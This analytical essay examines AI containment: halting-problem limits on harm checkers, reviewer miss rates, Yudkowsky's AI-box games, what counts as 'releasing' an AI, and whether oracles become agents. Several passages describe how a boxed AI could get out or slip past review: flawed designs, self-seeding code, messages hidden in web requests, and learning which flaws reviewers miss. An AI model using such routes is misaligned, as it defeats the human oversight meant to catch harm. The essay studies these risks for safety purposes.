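AI advice already made a large difference in 2025 on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four problem sets that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who worked without AI. But the AI models often scored higher alone than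 the novices did using them.

On balance, the novices therefore often reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people not getting the best out of the models, though overruling correct answers would have the same effect. Such results would give a company a reason to remove the person from the process. But in a containment scheme the person is there to stop harmful advice, which the comparison doesn't test because none of these models was trying to cause harm. A reviewer who spoils a few good answers may still be worth having if they also stop a disastrous one, but the study doesn't show how often novices could do that.

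### What a perfect checker could and couldn't do

The people in these studies had minutes or weeks, and most were beginners. But the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no computer program, even with unlimited time, could sort all safe outputs from all harmful ones.

Their argument builds on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing showed that no single program can correctly tell which will happen for every program and every input. This is known as the halting problem. Now suppose that someone had a perfect harm checker, which could take any program and say correctly whether running it would harm people. They could use it to solve the halting problem in three steps:

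1. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P in isolation, so that P can't affect anything.
2. Add an instruction at the end, so that if P ever finishes, the new program does something harmful.
3. Ask the harm checker about the new program. It is harmful if P finishes and harmless if P runs forever, so the checker's answer settles whether P finishes.

Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. A perfect harm checker could be used to do this, so it can't exist. Neither can a containment system that is guaranteed to run every harmless program and block every harmful one, because it would need such a checker.

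The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. It shows that no checker can be right about *all* programs, but not that any particular program is impossible to check. A program that adds two numbers, displays the result and stops is easy to check. The theorem also applies to ordinary software. No program can tell, for every piece of code a human might write, whether it will ever erase a disk, but people can still establish that many particular programs won't.

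Operators also don't have to decide whether every program is safe. They can use a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. For example, it might accept only programs that finish within a thousand steps and have no network access. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, which is consistent with the theorem. A very intelligent system couldn't get around the checker by writing a confusing program, because the checker would reject any program it couldn't prove safe.

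This reply works only as far as operators can define "safe." They can state exactly what it means for a program to finish within a thousand steps. Nobody has a comparable definition of a drug that is safe for a patient's future children, and a checker can't read a drug line by line as it can a program. A strict checker might also reject nearly all of the designs that made the system worth consulting. The shortage of valuable designs that come with proofs of the properties people care about is therefore a bigger practical obstacle than the halting problem.

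Proofs about advice to people with limited computing power lead to a similar division. Mattsson and colleagues proved that public advice which always lets a defender find her best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find his (see the previous section). Their proof is about who benefits from correct advice, not whether people can recognize it. But the step that lets an attacker work out his best strategy from the defender's also gives the defender a way to check the advice she receives.

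In an invented example, a museum guard can protect either a $3 million painting or a $2 million statue, and a thief will try to steal one of them. An adviser she doesn't trust tells her to stand by the painting on 60% of nights, chosen at random. She calculates that she would then lose $1.2 million on average, whichever object the thief tries to steal. She can use this plan to calculate the thief's best plan, which is to go for the painting 40% of the time. Against that plan, she loses $1.2 million on average wherever she stands, so no plan of hers can guarantee a smaller loss. The advice is therefore the best possible, regardless of who gave it or why.

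The guard could have solved such a small problem herself. In the large games that Mattsson and colleagues consider, she may be unable to find the plan but still able to check it. The check works because she knows all the rules and values. If she has the value of the statue wrong, she can confirm a plan that is best only under that mistaken value.

The check also does not help when the adviser has facts that its users lack. Mattsson and colleagues study this case too, but assume that both sides trust the adviser. They do not settle how an adviser should balance truthfulness against other aims, and mention that a well-informed adviser might have reason to mislead both sides if this helped the defender in the long run.

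They also show that true advice can be harmful even when everyone can verify it. In one of their games, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an adviser on her side can publicly prove which. Without an adviser, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2 points. With one, the adviser announces her strength whenever she is strong, and the attacker stays away, which gives her 3 points. But the attacker can then infer from the adviser's silence that she is weak, so he launches a major attack and she loses 10 points. Her average falls from 2 to −3.5, although the adviser never lies and is trying to help. Verifying that a statement is true is therefore not enough to establish that it is good advice.

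### Many designs, one reviewer

Even a good reviewer is likely to miss a flawed design if the system submits enough of them. As another invented example, suppose a contained system submits 20 flawed designs over several years, mixed in with sound ones, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each flawed design, independently of the others. The chance of catching all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%.

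Better reviewing helps, but reviewers would have to be extremely accurate. A reviewer who catches 99% of flawed designs would still have about an 18% chance of approving at least one if shown 20 of them. Reducing that chance to 1% would require missing only about one flawed design in 2,000. Even a success rate that is excellent for a single decision may therefore be far too low when one failure could cause a catastrophe, as might happen with a design for enhancing the reviewers themselves.

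Rejecting more designs also means losing sound ones. Suppose the 20 flawed designs are among 1,000, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the 980 sound ones. On average, the reviewer will reject 18 flawed designs and 98 sound ones, so more than five out of every six rejections are mistakes. A manager who later reviewed the rejections would mostly find good designs that the company could have used, and might tell the reviewer to be less strict.

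A second reviewer who also catches 90% of flaws, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would cut the chance of a failure from 88% to 18%. But two people with the same training probably miss the same things. If both would overlook a slow change in an alloy, the second review wouldn't help catch it. The flaws may also be related. If all 20 designs have the same kind of flaw, which the reviewer either can or can't spot, the chance that any gets through could be as low as 10%, but if one did, all 20 would.

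## Does using an AI's design count as letting it out?

When a reviewer approves an AI system's flawed design and a factory builds it, the system is still in its locked room. People who study containment disagree about whether it has nonetheless got out. One rule of the game that Yudkowsky called the AI-box experiment covers this case.

### The AI-box experiments

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to an online mailing list, introduced the game with an imagined argument. Someone proposes keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, with a single communication line to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. A skeptic replies that an AI smarter than any human would make them want to let it out. The proposer can't imagine anything the AI could say to do this, so the skeptic offers to play the AI and to pay $10 if the proposer still refuses to let it out after two hours.

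Under the rules Yudkowsky drew up after the first two games, the players type to each other in private. The gatekeeper, who plays the guard, has to keep talking for an agreed minimum time, but may refuse to let the AI out for a bad reason or no reason, and may drop out of character. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper settles any dispute about the rules. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Afterwards the players announce the result, and neither may reveal what they said unless both agree.

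Yudkowsky played the AI in March 2002 against Nathan Russell, with $10 at stake, and in July against David McFadzean, with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky played three more games after people began offering thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped playing.

The conversations are still secret. In a reply on the mailing list, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them. If they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will find it harder to tell themselves that it couldn't happen to them.

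Secrecy may make the games more unsettling, but it also makes them much weaker evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would also work on a laboratory's staff, or whether they wanted to help publicize a danger they already believed in. They also can't check that the players kept the rule against real payments. The two defeats make a conspiracy less likely, since someone rigging the results probably wouldn't have chosen to lose, but they don't explain why the other three gatekeepers gave in. Hal Finney (2002), a member of the list, wondered how committed the first two gatekeepers had been, and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that other people question each gatekeeper in public before the game. Yudkowsky liked the idea, and added that McFadzean had held out for around four hours. A trusted third party could also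 read a transcript and answer a few set questions about it, such as whether any money changed hands.

If the reports are honest, the games show that some people who felt sure they would refuse let the AI out anyway. That is enough to answer the proposer in the dialogue, who was relying on that feeling. The games show very little about how often this would happen. Even if the five games were a random sample, three wins for the AI would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, because the same person played the AI every time. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". One gatekeeper who let the AI out still supports confining AI systems.

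*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides better evidence on persuasion, from four preregistered experiments. Participants were randomly assigned to chat with a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that kept to a neutral topic, and weren't told whether their partner was human. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts. But the participants weren't guarding anything, so the experiments can't replace the missing transcripts.

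### The blueprint clause

Under one of Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player doesn't win by getting the gatekeeper to accept "a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device", a machine that would build things on the scale of molecules. Yudkowsky grants that a real AI could obviously use this to get loose. The rule therefore limits what the games can show about containment, however good the evidence.

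Giving the AI "input-only access" to the internet also gives it a way out, but doesn't count as letting it out. This access is supposed to let the AI read web pages without sending anything, but a computer has to send a request to read a page, and the wording of the request can carry a message.

Yudkowsky wrote the rule to test the claim that a superhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. If using the AI's blueprints had counted as letting it out, a gatekeeper who lost could have attributed the loss to the AI's engineering skill and still believed that no words could change a firm decision. Excluding blueprints makes the game harder for the AI player and makes a win more impressive.

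The game would also be a poor way to find out whether people can spot a dangerous blueprint. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say they have provided one, and both players must treat it as real. The AI player also supplies the results of any tests, so the gatekeeper can't announce that the cure killed the patients. If the AI player could win with a blueprint, they would only need to declare it safe. Yudkowsky did suggest a variant in which the AI can also win with a "Trojan Horse gift", but in that version a third person reads the conversation and judges whether this has happened.

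Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, had a gaming group that might have lost this variant. Sandberg (2002) told the list that the group had just accepted a proposal from a "posthuman with bad reputation", and advised children never to accept devices from superintelligences they don't know. Yudkowsky replied that a role-playing version should probably allow such an exit, since both sides in a role-playing game want a fair chance of winning. The experiment did not aim to give both sides a fair chance, so finding that the AI player had none would have been a fair answer to the question.

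A later game shows how much the rule leaves out. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss after two hours and 20 minutes to a gatekeeper who acted like a bureaucracy, repeatedly checking with colleagues or explaining that some test was illegal. The AI was still in its box at the end, but it had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones. The gatekeeper had also released into the atmosphere medical nanobots that the AI had designed and the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers had verified. The player remarked that in real life this would be "akin to AI out of the box", but that it didn't count under Yudkowsky's rules.

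One commenter doubted that even a real AI could sneak whatever it wanted past its operators. Someone replied that the nanobots wouldn't need malicious code. They might have a small flaw that killed some useful kind of bacteria, and people are bad at noticing what damages an ecosystem. Such a flaw, the reply argued, should be "pretty easy" to build in. The doubter was unconvinced, arguing that people have tools for analyzing programs and long experience of examining engineering blueprints, and that an unnecessarily complicated design would raise suspicion. They were disagreeing about whether the engineers could have caught the flaw, not about anyone's willpower. The gatekeeper had never agreed to let the AI go, and according to the player, the AI didn't need that agreement.

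### Three positions on release

People were arguing about what counts as getting out before the game existed. On a mailing list in December 1998, Brian Atkins asked whether it was impossible to contain a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that even software designed for security has flaws, that the AI could manipulate people, and that it might exploit the physics of its own hardware. He also argued that security would slow the AI down, perhaps a thousandfold, which could let less scrupulous groups reach superintelligence ten years earlier. Billy Brown (1998) added that the AI could give away extremely valuable programs that contained "seeds of itself".

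Atkins (1998) was not persuaded, and imagined a corporation that keeps its AI in a secure room, with no connection to other computers and very strict procedures for the people who talk to it. Atkins thought this should keep the AI contained, barring "some kind of silly plot device".

Atkins's view fits the narrow sense of release, in which the operators must knowingly lift the restrictions. The rules of the AI-box game also use this sense, although Yudkowsky plainly thinks that an AI can get loose in other ways. The definition is easy to apply because investigators can look up when a release happened and who authorized it. But it needs a second word, "escape", for an AI that breaks out through a software flaw, because nobody decided to release it.

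But Atkins's own example shows that the narrow sense leaves out the effects of what the AI writes. The corporation built its AI to "take down its corporate rivals more easily". If the plan works, rival companies go bankrupt and their employees lose their jobs because of what the AI wrote, even though the door stays locked and every procedure is in force. It is strange to call the AI contained just because it is still in the room. The corporation could prevent this by letting nothing out, but then its AI would be useless, just "a giant space heater" in the words of Dan Fabulich (2000).

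Other writers consider an AI released once it has effective influence over the world, whether or not anyone decided to release it. Brown's gift of a program is an early example, since the person who accepts it wants a useful program and does not mean to free an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's Alice, who builds what she can't understand, is another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same result across an economy. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that don't, so people hand over authority in small, sensible steps, each of which saves time or money. The AI systems end up with "effective control" without a coup and without anyone meaning to surrender it.

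*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a similar distinction from the International AI Safety Report, between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system gets around or opposes human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because they trust the system or have to keep up with competitors, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Passive loss of control is release in the wide sense, and it can happen without the system misbehaving.

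The wide sense covers too many cases. Millions of people carry umbrellas because of a weather model, and hardly anyone would say that the weather model is loose. Influence also differs from control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes looking at whether people control the things they care about, which they might do without directly controlling any AI system. For example, a town that wants to prevent drownings might evacuate whenever a flood model predicts high water. The model greatly influences the town, but it may also give residents more control over whether they drown.

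If some of an AI's influence is harmless and some isn't, release may be a matter of degree. James Rogers, whose message Fabulich was answering, wanted to put hard limits on an AI's computing resources until other safeguards were ready, and expected the limited AI to be extraordinarily useful in the meantime. Under such a scheme, the AI would be neither fully contained nor fully released. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) surveys definitions of loss of control, including some in which people lose control gradually, perhaps over years, and others in which an AI takes over suddenly.

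Judging by degree fits the examples best, because a forecast that ten people read and one that a government acts on differ in degree. But it is hard to enforce. A participant in a 2001 discussion imagined a boxed AI that only ever helps its visitors. An investor leaves with stock tips, another visitor with advice that saves a marriage, and a pharmacologist with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. Then the investor offers billions to have the AI run a fund, and the pharmacologist wants to give it a laboratory. Each step is only slightly bigger than the last, so anyone who judges by degree can approve them all. A fixed rule, such as a ban on giving the AI any laboratory equipment, is cruder, but people can tell when they are about to break it.

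### In charge on paper

People with the formal power to refuse an AI's proposals may still approve all of them. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) lists this as one of three ways for an AI to gain autonomy. The AI can escape, people can release it voluntarily, or it can remain "confined but effectively in control". In Sotala's example of the third, an AI officially only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

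In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) says the people in charge might not check advice because they lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to do so.

Even an expert can have too little time to evaluate a computer's advice. Sotala cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on missile-defense systems whose operators had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. A soldier whose robot points out a sniper is in a similar position. If soldiers have come to trust the robot, they are in effect carrying out its orders, and giving the robot its own gun would only remove the formality of their approval.

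People with plenty of time to check an AI's advice can still lack the motivation to challenge it. Sotala cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that bureaucrats often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame. Following an AI would protect them even better. Suppose an analyst has the time and ability to check the AI's advice, does so, and thinks it 60% likely to be wrong. She may lose her job if she objects and the advice turns out to be right, but nobody will blame her if she keeps quiet and it turns out to be wrong, because everybody else was wrong too. She will probably keep quiet, even though by her own estimate the company would do better if she spoke up.

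People become less confident about questioning an AI's advice as its reputation grows. In 1992 Friedman and Kahn discussed APACHE, a program that advised doctors. They warned that as doctors came to trust it, they might act on its recommendations automatically and find its authority harder to challenge, until in practice it dictated their decisions.

Sotala's argument doesn't show that every trusted adviser is in control. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends accepting an AI's recommendations by default where it has proved reliable. People could still override it, and would do so when they had evidence that it was mistaken or working outside its field. This seems reasonable, and most people treat a good doctor the same way. But it depends on somebody noticing the evidence and being willing to act on it, and Sotala expects both abilities to fade.

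A hospital that never overrides its AI's good advice looks the same from the outside as one that can no longer override any advice. Its managers could find out which it is by mixing 50 faulty plans in with the real ones, and stopping any that the staff approved before they reached a patient. If the staff caught 45, they would still have a real say, at least over mistakes of that kind, but if they caught only two, their authority would be merely formal.

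### Six cases

The positions lead to different conclusions about particular outputs. In each case below, the system stays in its locked room and a person decides to use what it wrote.

| What the system produces | Did operators knowingly lift a restriction? | Does the system gain effective influence? | How far out is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no answer | No | Rarely, since people wrote the question | Barely, unless the question is something like whether to launch a missile |
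| A forecast | No | Yes, if enough people act on it | Further out the more people act on it |
| A proof that a simple program has checked | No | Hardly, since the theorem is true whoever proved it | Barely, unless the result has a dangerous use |
| Program code that people run | Only if a rule forbade running it | Yes, unless they understand what it does | Depends on whether the code can reach one spreadsheet or a whole network |
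| A drug design that a company makes | Only if a rule forbade making it | Yes, if the drug has effects that nobody could check | Further out with every patient, and hard to reverse |
| A daily plan that staff always follow | No | Yes, if they no longer judge it | Furthest, if the plan covers everything the staff do |

In four of the six cases the operators lift no restriction, and in the other two they lift one only if a rule forbade running the code or making the drug. Asking only whether they have lifted a restriction will therefore do little to help operators decide which of these outputs to use. If a laboratory has a rule that nobody may make a compound from the system's designs without outside review, then people who skip the review are knowingly lifting a restriction, and making the drug is a release even in the narrow sense. Drexler's plan for a sealed laboratory had a rule of this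 kind, and the "release" it delayed was the release of the design. A laboratory can bring the narrow sense closer to the wide one by writing better rules, but only for dangers it has thought of.

The proof and the program code are both text that a computer processes, but a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, while code that people run can delete files or send messages without waiting for another decision. Code is therefore advice until someone starts it and action from then on. In Brown's example, the code contains part of the AI, and running it would free the AI in every sense of the word except the narrow one. Code can also do damage without containing any of the AI. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI, which remains confined while its hard-to-understand code quietly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google is the dominant world power.

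The drug and the daily plan give a system influence in different ways. A drug can do all its harm through one decision, and a company that stops selling it can't take back doses people have already swallowed. The daily plan gains influence through repetition, though any single day's plan may matter little. The staff can end that influence on any morning by writing their own plan, as long as they still know how.

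### What the definition decides

The definition of letting an AI out determines what the AI-box games are evidence for. The games test whether a gatekeeper will agree to open the box. Yudkowsky's three wins show that a gatekeeper's resolve can fail, but his two losses don't show that a careful laboratory could safely use an AI's inventions, because a gatekeeper could have accepted any number of inventions and still won.

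The answer also affects whether people have kept their promises. Suppose a company has promised never to release its AI without a vote of its board, and then sells a drug that the AI designed. The company has kept its promise if "release" means only letting out the AI itself, but may have broken it if the word also covers using the AI's designs. Both sides in a lawsuit could cite the same wording, so a company that makes such a promise should specify which outputs it covers.

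The definition doesn't change what happens to the patients. Atkins and Brown could agree that the AI never left its room, that nobody lifted a restriction, that the reviewers couldn't have found the drug's side effects and that a million people took it. They would then disagree only about whether to call this letting the AI out. Settling that wouldn't have helped the company decide whether to make the drug. The company needed to know whether anyone could find a flaw before it did harm, and whether anyone could repair the harm afterwards. Finding the flaw and repairing the harm are both harder if the drug is meant to enhance the reviewers, since it may change how they judge the result.

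## Does following an AI's advice make it an agent?

A harmful flaw in a design may be an ordinary mistake, or an agent may have chosen the design because of the flaw. Mistakes are easier to deal with because they aren't concentrated in the places reviewers never look. People who want a contained adviser therefore usually want one that isn't an agent. Some critics argue that no system could give very good advice without having goals. Others argue that any adviser becomes an agent once people follow its advice.

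### The tool AI debate

In a passage Grace quotes from *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky argues that even an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, though people who propose one often say it wouldn't because it would only answer questions. It has to choose what information to gather, which methods to try and, if it rewrites itself, what to change. People overlook this need because their own goals are hard to notice in easy cases. Someone who says "7:30" when a stranger asks the time doesn't notice wanting anything, but they wanted to answer, and they had earlier bought a watch and, as a baby, learned to turn their head.

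Good answers do require a powerful search, but a system can search for an answer without having a goal about the world. A program that solves a Sudoku with 51 empty squares finds the only correct solution among 9^51, or about 5 × 10^48, ways to fill them, yet nothing in its search favors a world with more Sudoku players. The oracle that Yudkowsky imagines going wrong does have a goal about the world. Its goal is to answer as many questions as possible, so it fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. The essay shows that a capable oracle must search as the Sudoku program does, but not that it must have a goal about the world. The distinction is harder to maintain if the oracle gathers its own information, because running an experiment changes the world.

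Developers can't solve this by adding a goal of leaving the world alone. Yudkowsky considers an oracle for which any effect other than its answers counts as infinitely bad. Its spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on objects outside the room, so every option is infinitely bad and the oracle can't use the goal to choose between them. He claims that building an oracle is a large problem of the same kind as giving an AI human values, not that it is impossible.

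Four years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the research organization where Yudkowsky worked for neglecting tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than most people can but only shows them, so the driver can take another road. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do most to raise some quantity, such as the chance of arriving by noon. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and some good alternatives. Programmers can build the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the action.

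Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles. People usually imagined an oracle either as an AI with bad goals that needed a box to contain it, or as one carefully designed with the goal of answering helpfully. A tool would have no motivations, so it would need neither the box nor the carefully designed goal. Muehlhauser, who then directed the Singularity Institute, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not written clearly about tool AI.

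Yudkowsky's 2012 *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* renames tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" and warns against reasoning about them from the example of Google Maps, because a route planner is far simpler than a human brain. The program that won the million-dollar Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and Yudkowsky thought it would be considerably harder to find out why it made a prediction than why a route planner chose a route.

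There is a good objection to the idea that a tool can simply display its reasoning, which is that readers may not be able to judge what it displays. Drivers can judge a route because they know what roads are and mostly want to arrive soon, and a bad route may delay them by an hour. A plan for reorganizing a country's hospitals could come with an honest summary of everything the system rated as important, and readers still might not be able to judge the plan. But this objection is about what readers can understand, and it doesn't show that the tool has goals of its own.

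In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen gave a different reason for doubting that tools would last. Even if people can build safe tools, Branwen argued, agents will outperform them. An agent is faster because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step, which is a large advantage in tasks such as trading shares. It can also learn and think better because it can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a hard case, instead of relying on people to make those choices, as a tool does.

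For a few years, large language models seemed to count against both sides. These models, which learn by predicting text, could do far more kinds of work than a route planner, yet they pursued very little on their own. Then developers connected them to web browsers and other programs, and trained them on whether they completed tasks. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) already described the leading systems as "increasingly capable generalist agents", and companies now sell agents that customers leave to work alone. Branwen was right that tools would give way to agents. But developers built these agents deliberately, because agents are more useful, so this history shows that people give up tools under competition, not that a tool turns into an agent by itself.

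### Does use or selection make an agent?

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain its observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page objected that the system would be an agent if people ran the experiments it suggested or acted on its advice "in any way".

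Taken literally, this is far too broad, because it would make a tide table an agent whenever a sailor used it to decide when to leave harbor. One participant replied that surely training, not use, determines whether a model is an agent. Another pointed out that developers can also make a model more agent-like after training through scaffolding, which is ordinary software that passes a model's outputs to other programs and returns the results. The first participant then widened "training" to include everything that goes into creating the system, but still excluded what people do in response to its outputs.

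Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's thirteen authors, gave the most exact version of this reply, posting as mattmacdermott. A powerful agent is a concern because its outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent them. If people plan to respond differently, the agent needs a different output to reach the same outcome. An oracle selects its answers by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on how people will respond.

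Let *y* be the system's answer and *r*(*y*) what the reader does after seeing it. An agent gives whichever *y* leads, through *r*(*y*), to the outcome that ranks highest under its goal. A truthful adviser gives whichever *y* best fits the facts, regardless of *r*. A change in the reader's habits may therefore change the agent's best answer, but not the adviser's. The adviser's answer can still have enormous effects through *r*(*y*).

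Training varies in how much it rewards outcomes. According to mattmacdermott, it is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, if those outcomes are further in the future, if feedback is faster, and if more of the world lies between the model and the result. At one extreme is a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's stock price. At the other is a system whose training scores only its answers. Today's language models are somewhere in between when developers train them on completed tasks. There are exceptions, since a developer could train a model only to imitate the stock-price system and end up with another agent.

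Another commenter doubted that a less agentic training method would be safer overall. For a given amount of computing power, such a method probably produces less agency, but it may also produce less ability. A company that needs a certain ability, such as curing cancer, would then have to use more computing power, which might bring the agency back. As an illustration, the commenter imagined developers picking a model's internal settings at random until they found a set that worked. This would avoid the usual training method but take an absurd amount of computing power, and hardly anyone would think it safer. Nobody in the discussion knew how to calculate the net effect, and the commenter thought it might take experiments to find out.

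### A program that grades chess moves

Bengio and colleagues wrote that a chess-playing AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier is not goal-directed if it learns to give high probability to what it has observed. Raymond D, another LessWrong commenter, replied that one could easily train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. That classifier becomes a player if people call its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without any change to the model.

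Suppose a chess program has studied a million finished games and grades each legal move in a position from 0 to 100. A student who looks up the grades after a game is using the program as a reference work. If someone adds one line of code that always plays the move with the highest grade, the program and that line together make a chess player, perhaps a very strong one. It will avoid an opponent's traps, much as if it were trying to win.

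The commenter who thought that being used makes a program an agent can explain why the opponent is in trouble, but has to accept some odd results. The grading program would be an agent while someone played its top move, stop being one when they ignored it, and become one again when they followed it a move later, even though its grading stayed the same throughout.

The selection test gives more consistent results. Suppose a player announces that they will always choose the move with the *second*-highest grade. A program trained only to match the results of past games gives the same grades as before, and the player makes slightly worse moves. If developers had instead rewarded the program whenever the players using its grades won, then with enough practice on such players it would learn to give the best move the second-highest grade. For an ordinary player, who picks the top-graded move, both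 programs might grade the same move highest, so only their grades for the unusual player show which program selects grades for their effects.

The test works only if the correct grade doesn't depend on the reader. A grade that means "the chance of winning if both sides play perfectly" meets this condition because it depends only on the position. But a grade might instead mean "the chance that this particular player goes on to win", which depends on the player's later moves, and those may depend on the grades. A nervous player might attack and win after seeing a grade of 90, but retreat and lose after seeing a 40. Both grades could then be fairly accurate, so accuracy alone wouldn't determine which one to give. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, which mattmacdermott set aside in a footnote. For advisers in general it is a large exception, because people often want to know what will happen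 after they take the advice.

Raymond D also worried that people might build an agent by accident, writing that developers can choose to create an agent but may not find it easy to choose *not* to. A consistent process that turns an oracle's answers into events is enough to create one, even if the oracle receives no information about the results. The extra line of chess code is such a process. So is a clerk who approves every recommendation, and an office can end up with such a clerk without anyone deciding to have one.

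Neither Raymond D nor Bengio, the paper's lead author, defended an absolute line between agents and non-agents. Raymond D agreed that there was a spectrum and thought the paper's proposals would push systems away from agency, although most of the safeguards looked likely to fail against superhuman abilities. In a later interview with Bengio, the podcast host Robert Wiblin said he had first understood Scientist AI to be something like a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Wiblin asked whether the idea was more consistent with agency than people had appreciated, and Bengio said yes.

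### Code copied into a robot

One participant accepted much of mattmacdermott's argument and thought that an oracle would probably be safe if some random process connected its answers to the world. But people use answers in obvious ways, such as asking what code to put into a robot and then putting it in. The participant asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could exert "optimization pressure on the world" when people use it this way.

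Following an AI's advice could make it an agent, because the person asking can supply the goal. Suppose a warehouse manager asks an oracle, "Which program would make this robot clear the floor fastest?" The true answer is whichever of all the programs the robot could run clears the floor fastest. The oracle has no stake in whether the floor is clear, but the manager does, and has asked for an output selected by its results. If the fastest program pushes workers aside, a truthful oracle will still supply it, because the manager didn't mention workers.

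Once running, the code steers around blocked aisles and tries again when a box slips, so it may be an agent even though the oracle that wrote it is not. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the same problem on a larger scale. According to the essay, a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer would list steps that could include building an agent to do it, and that list might be completely truthful.

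Whether the safeguards work also depends on how the manager words the question. Suppose the manager plans to delete any instruction that lets the robot move faster than walking pace. If they ask the original question, the oracle gives the same program as before, and the deletion slows the robot down. But if they ask which program would be fastest *after* their deletions, the true answer is a program that stays fast despite them, perhaps because its speed depends on several harmless-looking instructions. The manager has then asked the oracle to find a way past the safeguard, even though the oracle still has no goal.

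Bengio and colleagues recognize that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, following its advice, and reporting what happened. They treat this as misuse to prevent with technical safeguards, security and law. On LessWrong, mattmacdermott thought such a loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but that asking for a single plan was much less worrying. Another participant found this plausible but not certain.

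The difference between a loop and a plan is clear when the plan is a page of instructions. People who follow it may stop when something looks wrong, and the page doesn't change in response. In a loop, the system receives information that they have stopped, and its next answer can offer them another route. Code for a robot has features of both. The manager receives it once, like a plan, but it contains its own loop, since the robot keeps sensing and adjusting after the oracle has finished. An operator who allows single plans and forbids loops would therefore also need a rule about plans that run by themselves.

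### The system and its users

Another commenter suggested that a model might not be an agent by itself, while the model together with the way people use it is one. They added that the way of using it might not be an agent by itself either. Without this condition, almost anything a person uses would qualify. A pharmacologist with a table of melting points is an agent, but only because the pharmacologist already was one. In the chess example, neither the grading program nor the line of code that plays its top-rated move has a goal, but together they play to win.

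The two verdicts can therefore come apart in either direction.

| Arrangement | Is the system alone an agent? | What about the system with its users? |
|---|---|---|
| A program learns grades from old games, and a student weighs them | No | The student is the agent, and decides each move |
| The same program, but someone always plays its top grade | No | Yes, and nobody judges the moves |
| A program learns from whether its readers win, and a student weighs its grades | Yes | The student decides, but the program selects grades for their effect on the student |
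| A truthful oracle writes code, and a manager copies it into a robot unread | No | Yes, once the robot runs code that pursues the manager's stated aim |

For containment, assessing the system together with its users matters more than assessing the system alone, because containment is about effects on the world, and the users help produce them. A laboratory that examined only the oracle could correctly conclude that it had no goals, and still have a robot pushing workers aside. The broader assessment also covers an adviser selected for outcomes, because its effects on readers are part of what the system and its users do together. It is more useful to ask whether the people involved still judge what happens and could stop it than whether the combination contains an agent, since most of those people are already agents.

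The narrower verdict still matters because it affects how well human review works. The reviewer in the earlier example, who catches 90% of flaws, would let through about two of the 20 flawed designs on average if the flaws were ordinary mistakes. But if training had rewarded the system for getting flawed designs approved, it might have learned which flaws the same reviewer overlooks, and all 20 could get through. A truthful adviser can still be catastrophically wrong, but its errors aren't selected to get past the reviewer.

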